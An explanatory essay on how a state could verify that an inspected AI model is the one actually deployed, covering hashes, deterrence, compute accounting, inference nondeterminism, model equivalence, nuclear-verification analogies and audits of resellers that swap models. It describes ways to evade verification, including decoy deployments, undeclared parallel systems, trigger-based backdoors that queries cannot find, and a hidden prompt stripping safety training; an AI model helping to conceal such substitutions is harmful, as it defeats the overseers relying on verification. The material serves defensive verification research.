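# Showing that an inspected AI model is the one that holds power

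## What must be shown after a model has been inspected

In arms control and other agreements between states, verification means checking that another party is keeping its word. It became a research field for artificial intelligence only in the last few years, and most of the work concerns rules on how companies and states build and release AI systems. A narrower problem arises when an agreement depends on the character of one particular system. In this case, one side has let a rival inspect its AI, the rival has found the system's objectives acceptable, and the system is about to receive real authority. Even a thorough inspection covers only one file on one day, and the authority goes to whatever runs afterwards, so the rival still needs evidence that the running system is the one it inspected.

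Suppose that states A and B both claim a strait, and their coastguards have come close to firing on one another. They agree that B will let an AI model, M, decide how its patrol ships respond to A's vessels. M runs in a data centre on B's territory and sends orders to the ships. A's experts have inspected M and accept its objectives, which, for example, put avoiding a fight above gaining territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for these roles. B is the prover, the party whose AI is being checked, and A is the verifier, the party checking it.

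### From the inspected file to the ships

M is a neural network, and A's experts mostly examined its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Developers set the weights during training by running enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. During inference, when the network is in use, it takes in a radar report and produces an order, and its weights stay fixed. The difference matters to A because even a little more training would produce a different model from the one A's experts examined.

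A model's weights run inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and may route some requests to other models. The scaffold can change behaviour as much as the weights can. An instruction to treat every approaching vessel as hostile would make a peaceful M dangerous without any change to its weights, and a routing rule could send all the difficult cases to a model that A has never seen.

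So there is a chain with four links: the file and scaffold A inspected, the weights B's engineers load onto the chips, the answers the chips compute, and what the ships then do. A can be no more confident in the last link than in any link before it.

The standard tool for identifying the inspected file later is a hash, a short code that a public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Nobody can rebuild M from the 64 characters either, which matters to B because a model's weights are among its developers' most valuable secrets. If A's inspectors compute the hash of the file they inspect and B publishes it, B has made a commitment, meaning that it has tied itself to that file without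 revealing it. Anyone who later gets brief access to the file on B's machines can recompute the hash and compare.

The method also works on events. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which the verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the prover must be able to show later that its declared work matches the hashes. For M, a commitment should cover the scaffold as well as the weights. Even then, B could leave the committed files unused and load something else.

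B has four ways of defeating the arrangement:

- *Substitution* is running a different model from the one that A inspected: B's engineers load a more aggressive model, N, and label its orders as M's.
- *Alteration* is changing M or its scaffold after the inspection: B gives M another week of training on B's own naval doctrine.
- A *parallel system* is an undeclared AI built or run beside the inspected one: M directs the patrols exactly as agreed while B trains a much stronger model elsewhere and uses it to plan a seizure of the strait.
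- A *bypass* leaves the inspected model running while the real decisions come from somewhere else: M issues its orders, and the captains follow another set from naval headquarters.

The categories have no sharp boundaries. Enough alteration amounts to substitution, and sameness is a matter of degree, since even an unchanged model can word its answer differently from run to run. Bypass is especially difficult for A. If B keeps M running purely as a front, M is a decoy deployment, and it will pass every technical check on the model because it is M and it is running.

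### How sure the verifier has to be

A cannot be certain of every link, but may not need to be. Cryptographers traditionally modelled two types of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described a type between the two, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy, where institutions cannot risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation that follow exposure.

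Their definition turns on a number they call the deterrence factor, ε, which lies between 0 and 1. A procedure has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε (strictly, at least ε times the chance that the attempt would have worked). They left the number adjustable because a cheat may weigh the risk against the benefit. The weighing is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that A detects the cheating, *S* what detection costs B, and *g* what B gains. If B keeps its gain whether or not A finds out, its expected return from cheating is *g* − *pS*, and cheating does not pay when

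*pS* > *g*.

If detection wipes out the gain, B collects *g* only when it escapes detection. Its expected return falls to (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*, so a smaller penalty, *S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, is enough. With an even chance of detection, the penalty must exceed the gain if A can reverse it, and twice the gain if A cannot. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on cheating in supply chains, gives the formula for reversible gains and recommends designing for retained gains wherever nobody can claw them back. Both formulas assume a risk-neutral party making a single choice. Repeated dealings and risk aversion strengthen deterrence.

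In the strait, if A discovers that B has been running N, it can insist on M's return, which removes much of B's benefit. But B still has a stronger undeclared model after A discovers it, so deterring B requires *pS* > *g*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, even perfect detection will not deter B when its gain exceeds the penalty. The penalty may also shrink if the new system helps B withstand sanctions. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee of detection holds whatever the opponent's motives, but deterrence works only on an opponent with more to lose than to gain.

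Where that holds, A's task is easier than ordinary computer security. A bank has to stop every intrusion into its servers, because one may be enough to do serious harm, whereas A only needs a good chance of noticing cheating. Random checks can provide that chance with little effort when B cheats often, but they are unlikely to catch a single act. Suppose that A re-examines 1 per cent of M's orders, chosen at random, and can always recognise an order that came from another model. If B uses N for 300 orders, the chance that all 300 escape re-examination is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If B uses N for only one decisive order, the chance that it escapes is 99 per cent.

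Aumann and Lindell calculated the saving for their own problem, in which two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they were prepared honestly. Three copies, with a matching setting elsewhere in the procedure, give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give roughly 9/10. The comparable multiplier in a procedure built to withstand malicious parties was at least 680, though its designers conjectured that 160 might be enough.

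A is worse off than the bank in one respect, because the bank owns its servers, whereas B owns the building and the chips and pays the engineers.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, treat verification as a kind of bookkeeping. The quantity they account for is "compute", the work done by specialised AI chips. Electricity would be a poor substitute because it has so many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. Organisations would declare, confidentially, which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they run on them. The verifier then has to establish that the declared uses are compliant and that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues split each of these in two:

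- Subgoal 1.A: the declared work really took place as declared, so that the stated model produced the stated outputs.
- Subgoal 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- Subgoal 2.A: the known data centres are not doing undeclared work on a large scale.
- Subgoal 2.B: there are no undeclared large clusters, whether in one place or spread over many.

If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale use of AI chips can be breaking the rules. In the example, A's inspection of M addressed 1.B for one model. The other three subgoals still have to be met.

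Checking declared uses is the half that deals with substitution and alteration. If N produced an order that B attributes to M, the declaration is false, and 1.A is where to catch it. The same goes for secret extra training, but if B openly declares the retrained model without having obtained approval for it, the declaration is true and the breach falls under 1.B. The scaffold fits less neatly, because Baker and colleagues count a model's inputs as data, which would include its written instructions, but by "code" they mean mainly training algorithms. A would have to make sure that the agreement also names the tools and the routing rules.

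Ruling out undeclared uses is the half of the task that addresses the parallel system. B might train its stronger model on spare capacity in a data centre that A knows about (2.A) or in a secret facility (2.B). How much computing power a state could hide can only be estimated.

Neither half would detect the bypass, except by accident. The second half may expose it if the captains take their orders from a large undeclared AI. If the orders come from an admiral, or from a small model on a handful of chips, all the accounts balance even though M decides nothing. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because closer supervision would intrude on ordinary computing. They concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous. Generating orders for a few dozen ships would fall far below the threshold. This also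 weakens the check on M itself, since B could run N for the coastguard on a scale that the accounting would miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, might make it possible to check even small deployments, because both reveal what the chips are running.

A verification scheme is also only about as good as its weakest subgoal. If A would catch a false declaration 95 times in 100 and a hidden cluster 20 times in 100, a rational B builds the hidden cluster, and A's chance of detection is 20 per cent. (Small violations spread over several subgoals complicate the calculation.) Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of evidence for each subgoal. They describe six: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower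 programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, though their strength depends on how many accomplices B needs and how loyal they are. These layers also have the best chance of exposing a bypass, because a captain who receives two sets of orders would know about it and could report it.

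### What is feasible, and what governments have agreed

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could verify many international agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware alone. For rules on the computations inside data centres, the kind M's case requires, it rates verifiability as "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. In one approach, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where tests could run on secret models without exposing them.

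They reached this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. The assumption about small sites makes their task wider than that of Baker and colleagues, who mostly leave small-scale computing aside. The ratings are still expert judgements about equipment, most of which nobody has built or attacked. They are also much worse outside the data centre. Harack and colleagues rate verifiability for AI-enabled weapons as "Very limited" now and "Limited" after the same five years, so A would do well to insist that M stay in its data centre and not move aboard armed ships.

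The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 do not oblige either state to prove which model it is running or who gives the orders. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military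 AI*. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

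## What counts as the same model: one prompt run 1,000 times

An agreement that puts M in charge of patrol ships needs a rule for deciding whether the model running next month is still M. Checking that it gives the same answer to the same question won't work, because a single model, run the way companies ordinarily run them, can give different answers. Horace He and colleagues showed this in a September 2025 experiment, reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

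The experimenters gave a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, normally with some randomness. The experimenters removed this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. They still got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

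The answers were each 1,000 tokens long, and all began with the same 102 tokens, ending "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After a split, the answers drift further apart because the model bases each new token on all the text before it. Since no answer appeared more than 78 times, two runs picked at random would match from start to finish in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. If A reran one of M's longer orders and got different wording, it would learn almost nothing about whether B had cheated.

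The cause is how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every step. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, which loses the remaining 3.4, so the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the experimenters added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

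The variation came from other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides each long sum among the chip's cores. So the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences in rounding are tiny, and they change the answer only where two tokens have almost equal scores. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which carry out thousands of operations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication gave identical results all 1,000 times it was run on one chip.

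He and his colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the new software took 55, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. Even with the fix, a different chip or a new version of the software may give different results, which matters to A.

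### Four degrees of sameness

"The same model" can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

- *Bitwise identity*: two files agree in every bit. The test is to compare their hashes.
- *Functional identity*: two files give the same output for every possible input, though they may store the weights differently. The test is to rearrange one file until it matches the other, or to prove that no input separates them.
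- *Behavioural sameness*: two models give each answer with nearly the same probability, within an agreed tolerance. The test is to put the same prompts to both and compare the results statistically.
- *System identity*: the weights and the whole scaffold are the same. The test is to hash every component, and then hash the list of hashes.

A very small network shows how these can differ. It has one input, *x*, and two hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Unit 1 computes max(0, *x*) and unit 2 computes max(0, *x* − 1). The output is 2 times unit 1 plus 5 times unit 2. For *x* = 3, the units give 3 and 2, and the output is 16.

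Flipping any single bit in the file changes the hash, but the effect on the output depends on which bit flips. Suppose the file stores the output weight 2 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Flipping the last bit turns 2 into 2.015625, and the output rises from 16 to about 16.05. Flipping the sign bit turns 2 into −2, and the output falls to 4. Both new hashes look equally unlike the old one, so A cannot tell from a failed comparison whether the change was trivial or severe.

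Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, reorders the numbers in the file and so changes its hash. The output is now 10 plus 6 instead of 6 plus 10, and the function is unchanged for every *x*. A layer of *n* units has *n*! possible orders, and the possibilities multiply from layer to layer, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes. Two hidden layers of ten units each allow up to 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, orderings of one network, too many for B to publish a hash for each.

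A could instead put the units back in order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match a reference network, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes an extension to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These methods were developed for merging models and generating new ones. The search is approximate, so failing to line up two files would not prove that their functions differ. Reordering also cannot undo every change that leaves the function the same. In the small network, B could double the weight going into unit 1 and halve the weight coming out of it without changing the function, and no reordering would recover the original file.

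No known general test can quickly show that two networks agree on every input. A can show that they differ by finding one input on which they disagree, but showing that they agree means ruling out every such input. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) covers networks whose units use max(0, ·), as in the example. A computer can efficiently check whether two such networks agree everywhere if they have one hidden layer. With two or more, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that gives zero everywhere unless some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast way to tell this network from one that always gives zero would also be a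 fast way to find out whether such formulas can be satisfied, which is a hard problem. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking for approximate agreement, where two networks never differ by more than a set amount, is also coNP-complete.

These results concern the worst case, which a treaty can usually avoid. If B needs to rearrange M's weights to suit new chips, it can declare the rearrangement. A then applies the same steps to the inspected file and checks that the hashes match. The problem arises only if B presents an unfamiliar file and claims that it is M in another form, and A should reject such a claim.

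Rounding changes both the file and the function. Suppose training had set the first output weight to 2.03, and an engineer rounds it to 2 to save memory. The output for *x* = 3 falls from 16.09 to 16. Companies routinely round the weights of large models, sometimes storing each in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values. The rounded model usually behaves much like the original, and whether it still counts as M depends on the tolerance.

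Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that M's answer to a given prompt falls in some set of answers *S*, and *Q*(*S*) the same probability for the other model. The two models are the same within a tolerance δ on that prompt if |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)| ≤ δ for every *S*. With a δ of 0.01, the other model could open fire in one encounter out of a hundred where M never would. Limiting only the average difference over many prompts would be looser still, because a large difference on a rare prompt barely changes the average.

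The experiment with the Feynman prompt also shows that the result depends on whether the verifier compares whole answers or single tokens. The rewritten software always gives the same answer, and the ordinary software gives that answer at most 78 times in 1,000, so δ would have to be above 0.9 for whole answers. But if the verifier compares only the next token, given identical text up to that point, the two are nearly the same, even where the answers first differ. A small tolerance is realistic only for next-token comparisons.

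In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) base such a comparison on a written specification of the architecture, weights, arithmetic precision, token-sampling settings and random seed. They run the specified model on hardware that the verifier trusts, measure how much honest runs vary, and flag outputs that vary more. If the parties accept several kinds of chip as honest, the allowed range widens to cover all of them. That is fairer to the prover but leaves more room for small deviations.

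Even a perfect result covers only the kind of prompts tested. If A puts 3,000 randomly chosen prompts to both models and finds no difference, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that they differ on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the kind it sampled. But B might have trained N to depart from M only when a radar report contains a particular call sign, which a random sample is unlikely to include. A cannot test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts just 20 tokens long. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can alter a model so that nobody who only queries it can feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original.

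The scaffold needs its own test. If B changes M's system prompt, its standing written instructions, from "warn a vessel twice before using force" to "warn a vessel once", the hash of the weights stays the same even though the orders have changed. Software that looks purely technical can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and for some time English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

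A hash of the whole system would expose changes like these if it covered the serving software and its settings as well as the prompts, tools and routing rules. But some parts have to change while the system works. M's memory changes with each day's encounters, so a hash that included it would stop matching within a day. The agreement should instead specify the procedure for adding to M's memory and require B to log the contents. B could still influence M by giving it selected or false reports, and no test of identity would reveal this.

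### Matching a reference or checking agreed attributes

Arms-control specialists have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector has to establish that the object in a closed container is a real warhead without learning how it works. Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. A treaty on dismantling warheads could not avoid the problem.

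Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two approaches. In the template approach, inspectors measure the radiation from a reference object, the "golden warhead", and compare every later object with that record. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Trusted Radiation Identification System, developed by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, identifies the plutonium cores of weapons using just 16 numbers. In the attribute approach, the parties agree on properties that a warhead must have, and no reference object is needed. A Russian system checked for the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1.

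Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Templates suit a treaty that covers many items of one type, while attributes suit a mix of types that share features. An attribute test cannot tell one type of warhead from another. It might also pass a suitable lump of plutonium that had never been part of a weapon.

For M, the template is the inspected file or its hash. The attributes would be agreed properties, such as an upper limit on size, or holding fire in at least 99 of 100 agreed scenarios. Any model with those properties would qualify, including N if B had trained it to pass. That would be enough if A cared only about those properties. But A accepted M after examining its weights and judging its objectives, and another model's good behaviour in 100 scenarios would not show that A's judgement applied to it.

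A template is only as reliable as its reference object. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes taking the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is very probably real, because the owner's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. A can borrow part of this idea by choosing when to inspect and taking the hash from the machines that are sending orders to the ships, rather than from a file that B hands over. The inference is weaker for M, however, because B could leave M running as a decoy without risking its survival, as it would by deploying fake warheads.

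Once a warhead has matched the template, inspectors can seal it, follow it to the dismantling plant and see it destroyed. M, however, goes on working after the match, and B could replace it a minute later. M is also easy to copy, so finding it on one server doesn't show what the next one is running. A would need to repeat the test often or monitor the machines between tests.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) gives three goals for template verification: sensitivity (rejecting fakes), specificity (accepting the real thing) and privacy (collecting no secrets). A hash is extremely sensitive and reveals almost nothing, but it has poor specificity because it rejects M if anyone reorders two units. Comparing answers with a tolerance is more specific but somewhat less sensitive. It also makes privacy harder to protect, because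 someone has to run M's secret weights to make the comparison.

Even the hash has to come from a machine that both states trust. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with the "information barrier", a device that takes secret measurements and displays only a harmless result such as "yes" or "no". The inspector has to trust the device, but nobody can check an integrated circuit with millions of microscopic parts for hidden functions. Kowitt and colleagues therefore built theirs from about 500 ordinary electronic components, each large enough to X-ray. It distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, and it displayed only neutron counts from two short time windows. They leave open how inspectors would check the rest of the apparatus, including the neutron detector, and how they would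 guard against parts tampered with before delivery. A computer that hashes M's weights would be far more complicated than their circuit.

Nuclear arms control is more useful here as a source of methods than as a record of success. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest verification systems that states have widely used, but those systems tracked nuclear material, delivery vehicles and test explosions. Systems for identifying individual warheads have worked in trials and demonstrations, where nobody had a strategic reason to defeat them.

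### Strict and tolerant definitions

The treaty should require bitwise identity for M's stored weights and the fixed parts of its scaffold. Comparing hashes takes little computation and leaves little to argue about. If the hashes differ, B has changed something and has to explain what. The comparison catches alterations that no amount of questioning would reveal, because any alteration changes some bits. A match does not show that M was safe to begin with, since any hidden flaw that A's experts missed would still be there.

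The treaty can allow routine changes without loosening a strict definition of the same model. Honest operators often change a model's files to fix bugs, move to new chips, or save money by rounding weights. If every change set off an accusation, A would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and B would have a ready excuse for a dishonest change. The treaty could instead list several approved versions of M, one for each type of chip, and add a version only after A has repeated the conversion itself. Approving rearranged weights would then be a formality, but rounded weights would need new tests because rounding changes the function. The treaty would also need a threshold for how much change makes a new model that A must inspect from the beginning.

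Outputs are a harder case, because if the treaty required an exact match and B ran M on ordinary software, A would accuse an honest B most of the time. The treaty could set a tolerance based on measured honest variation, as Karvonen and colleagues do, but B could then hide small deviations within it. Or it could remove the variation by requiring B to use fixed chips and software that adds numbers in a fixed sequence. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the improved version of such software took about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. That is a burden for a company with millions of customers but a small one for a coastguard with a few dozen ships. A should insist on the fixed arrangement for M, so that a single order that does not match is strong evidence of substitution, alteration or a fault.

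Tolerance makes more sense where the stakes are lower and the verifier cannot see the machines. A company that rents access to a model mostly wants to know that it is getting the quality it pays for, and it can check this with statistical tests on answers, without seeing the provider's weights. Random checks also work better there, because a provider that serves a cheaper model does so thousands of times, whereas B might need N only once.

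A cannot use a template to enforce the rule against a parallel system, because it has no reference copy of a model that B has kept secret, and a hash can identify only a file that A already knows about. The rule "no stronger undeclared system" has to define the banned system by attributes, such as the computing power used to train it or its scores on agreed tests. Some cases near the threshold will be doubtful, and B can build a model that falls just short of it.

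## Identifying a model from its answers: audits of resold AI services

Anyone who rents an AI model over the internet faces an everyday version of A's problem. The model runs on someone else's machines, and the customer sends prompts and receives answers through an application programming interface (API) without ever seeing the weights. Many customers buy from resellers, who charge less than the developer or serve countries where the developer does not sell. A reseller can advertise an expensive model, send the prompts to a cheaper one, and keep the difference in cost.

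*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether resellers supply the AI models they advertise. The researchers describe it as the first systematic audit of this market. They collected resellers' addresses from the published code of papers accepted at two conferences in 2024, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down before the team finished writing.

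### Eleven failures in 24 tests

Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services that each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 combinations. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that asks a model a set of chosen questions and converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space. It then reports the known model whose point is nearest, and a shorter distance means a better match.

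In 11 of the 24 combinations, the nearest model was not the one the service advertised. In three more, the nearest model was the advertised one, but the distance was over 1.25 times the distance the team measured for the developer's own service. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked most like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Two services' GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, another small model, and two services seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

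How much these failures prove depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags an honest service. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services they had set up, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5 per cent of the time, so fewer than one of 24 honest combinations would fail by chance. But when Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested 16 genuine services against their own reference answers, LLMmap wrongly flagged five. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest combinations would fail. Fang and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had adapted the older tools to their own set-up, so their figure may overstate LLMmap's error rate.

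Some of the 11 failures also make no commercial sense. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, so the apparent substitutes were the more expensive models. The two services whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics problems. A model that small should have done far worse, which suggests that the services used it for only some requests or that LLMmap misidentified the model. Cases are most convincing when different kinds of evidence agree. One service's DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the ordinary chat model, gave answers statistically different from the official ones, and scored about 39 points lower on the same mathematics problems.

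A correct match also does not show that the service is faithful. Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model on all three services, yet it answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.82 per cent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. In M's case, that would be a change to the scaffold, which a test of the model's identity would miss.

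### How a test from outside works

Most of these audits follow the same steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Ordinary requests are harder for the provider to recognise as a test, while unusual ones may bring out larger differences between models.
2. Send them to the service and collect the answers, fixing settings such as the temperature.
3. Collect answers to the same prompts from a reference copy, a version of the advertised model that the auditor trusts.
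4. Reduce the comparison to one number that grows as the two sets of answers diverge.
5. Set a false-alarm rate, usually 5 per cent. The auditor works out how large the number would get by chance if both sets came from the same model, and accuses the service only if the result exceeds a level that an honest service would reach 5 per cent of the time.

A test's power is the share of real substitutions it detects. Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power, unless the auditor collects more answers.

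In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat several kinds of API audit as one statistical question: do two samples of answers come from the same distribution? Their test checks whether the service's answers differ from the reference answers more than answers from one source differ among themselves. They also released a million answers from five models, including rounded and watermarked versions, for others to try new tests on. All such tests check whether the service behaves like the reference model.

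Their method requires several answers to each prompt, and a provider may notice the repetition. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each prompt to the service only once and drew the prompts from real users' conversations (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). They also generated *m* answers to each prompt from the reference copy, with *m* = 100 in their experiments.

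Each answer then gets a score. For every token in it, the auditor looks up that token's place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens (1 for the likeliest), takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the answer. An answer full of tokens that the reference model rates as unlikely gets a high score. The rank of the service's answer to prompt *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/*m*) × (*L*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ*E*ᵢ),

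where *L*ᵢ is the number of reference answers with a lower score, *E*ᵢ is the number with an equal score, and *U*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of the 100 reference answers score lower, four score the same and *U*ᵢ is 0.5, the rank is 0.64.

If the service is running the advertised model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread out evenly. To measure how far they depart from an even spread, Zhu and colleagues sort them from smallest to largest and calculate

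ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *n* is the number of prompts, *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank, and the sum runs over all *n* of them. The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where that rank would sit if the spread were perfectly even. With four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which would mean that the service keeps choosing unlikely words, give about 0.78. An honest service would exceed roughly 0.43 only one time in 20, so the auditor would accuse the second service.

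Zhu and colleagues tried the test with 100 prompts on providers that replaced anything from none to all of their answers, and averaged its statistical power over that range. A score near 1 would mean that the test caught almost every provider, however few answers it replaced. When the substitute was the same model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, the scores were 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. With 8-bit rounding they were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. Since the test flags an honest service about 5 per cent of the time, it did no better than chance on Gemma and Mistral with 8-bit rounding. It did much better when the provider added a hidden system prompt meant to make the model ignore its safety training, with scores between 0.86 and 0.89.

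The team also tested companies that sell access to freely available models. The test flagged Llama at two companies in 96 and 99 per cent of runs, and Gemma at one of them in 31 per cent. It also flagged the same models in 6 to 9 per cent of runs on a different type of chip, which should count as honest. The older method of comparing text flagged one company's Mistral in every run, but the rate fell to 21 per cent once the team restored a space that the service had left out at the start of each answer. Any difference in how a model is deployed can trigger a test like this, and the result does not show which difference did.

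Because the score uses the reference model's token probabilities, the auditor needs a working copy of the weights, so the test suits models that anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Other methods need less access. Fang and colleagues use facts that a model can barely recall. Most large models give the same height for Everest, and on a very obscure subject a model may give a different answer each time. Between these extremes are questions that one model consistently answers in a way other models seldom do, sometimes wrongly. The auditor generates hundreds of such numerical questions, keeps those that the developer's official service answers consistently, and measures how often that service later gives a different answer. A reseller fails if its answers differ from the official ones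 significantly more often than that.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship early in 2026, used 681 questions. The official service's answers differed from its recorded answers 4.3 per cent of the time, and the method allows a rate of up to about 6.5 per cent to account for sampling error. At one reseller, the model sold under that name gave different answers 47.9 per cent of the time. In tests on 16 official services, the method caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it flagged none of the official services when no model had been substituted. It flagged seven of 28 resold models, two of them close to the threshold. The auditor needs only ordinary paid access to the official service and the reseller. Once the questions are ready, an audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

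The easiest signal to collect is the number of tokens in each prompt, which APIs usually report. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the counts for a fixed set of texts work as a rough fingerprint. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested this on 24 pairs of services, using 30 texts for each pair. A pair's score is the share of texts on which the two services' counts differ by the same amount, which allows for a hidden system prompt that adds a constant number of tokens. On the 12 pairs used to set the threshold, the score perfectly distinguished pairs from the same model family from unrelated ones.

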